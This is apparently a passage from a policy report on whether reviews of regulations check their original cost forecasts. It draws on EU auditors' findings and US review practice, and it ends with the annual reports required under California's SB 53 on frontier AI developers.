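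A review may change nothing even if it is done on time. In *From review to reform* (2026), the committee writes that it has seen many reviews recommend well-supported amendments that nobody made. It wants each such recommendation to have a timetable and a named team or official responsible for it.

The EU has similar difficulties. The European Court of Auditors examined reviews from 2013 to 2016 in four Commission departments and found that 69 of 85 were late. Evaluations and broader "fitness checks" were just over 16 months late on average. If an evaluation of the invented rule were due after three years and ran that late, legislators would get it more than four years after the rule began. The auditors also checked 80 completed reviews for acknowledged data problems and found them in two thirds. Of 34 recent laws, 32 had a review clause, but the EU institutions had not agreed on a definition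 of the term, so it was often unclear whether a clause called for a full evaluation or a short progress report.

The Commission did not always use its own findings either. In a November 2013 review, it acknowledged that the official test for car emissions might not represent real driving, but it did not take this into account in an impact assessment on vehicle emissions two months later. The "Dieselgate" scandal over diesel cars' emissions broke in September 2015.

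Every US administration since President Carter's has told agencies to reassess existing rules, but Fraas and colleagues write that these reviews rarely repeat the original cost-benefit analysis. President Trump's 2017 order to cut two rules for each new one led agencies to estimate the savings from repealing or revising rules, which meant making new forecasts rather than checking old ones. Under a separate law, agencies must review a rule within ten years if it significantly affects many small organisations, so a federal testing rule for a dozen large AI developers probably wouldn't be covered.

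We therefore have only partial evidence on how often these reviews test the original cost forecast. US reviews rarely do. UK guidance calls for the comparison, but there seems to be no published count of how many departments make it, and the backlog figures measure only lateness. The EU auditors' figures on delays and data don't show how often it happens either. A review's purpose may also affect what reviewers look for. Gibson wants reviews to find rules that burden business too heavily and hold back growth. A department can do that without checking the forecast, and it has less reason to look for rules that cost more to enforce than ministers had promised.

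California's SB 53 requires three annual reports, all starting by January 1, 2027. The Office of Emergency Services must summarise incidents, and California Agency Reports lists no end date for that report. Under the text of the law in AGORA, the Attorney General must summarise reports from developers' employees, and the Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer".

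The Department of Technology's report could be the most useful for checking forecasts. It must consider whether a company can tell before training a model that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify that. Doing this well would probably involve counting the developers covered, although the law doesn't require a count. The incident summaries may help test forecasts of incident reporting. None of the three reports has to cover what developers spent, what they would have done anyway or how many complied.

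Legislators could ask the agencies to add those figures, but there is no official forecast of developers' costs to compare them with. Legislators could still check the state's forecast of its own spending, starting with the $618,000 a year that the Office of Emergency Services requested to handle reports.
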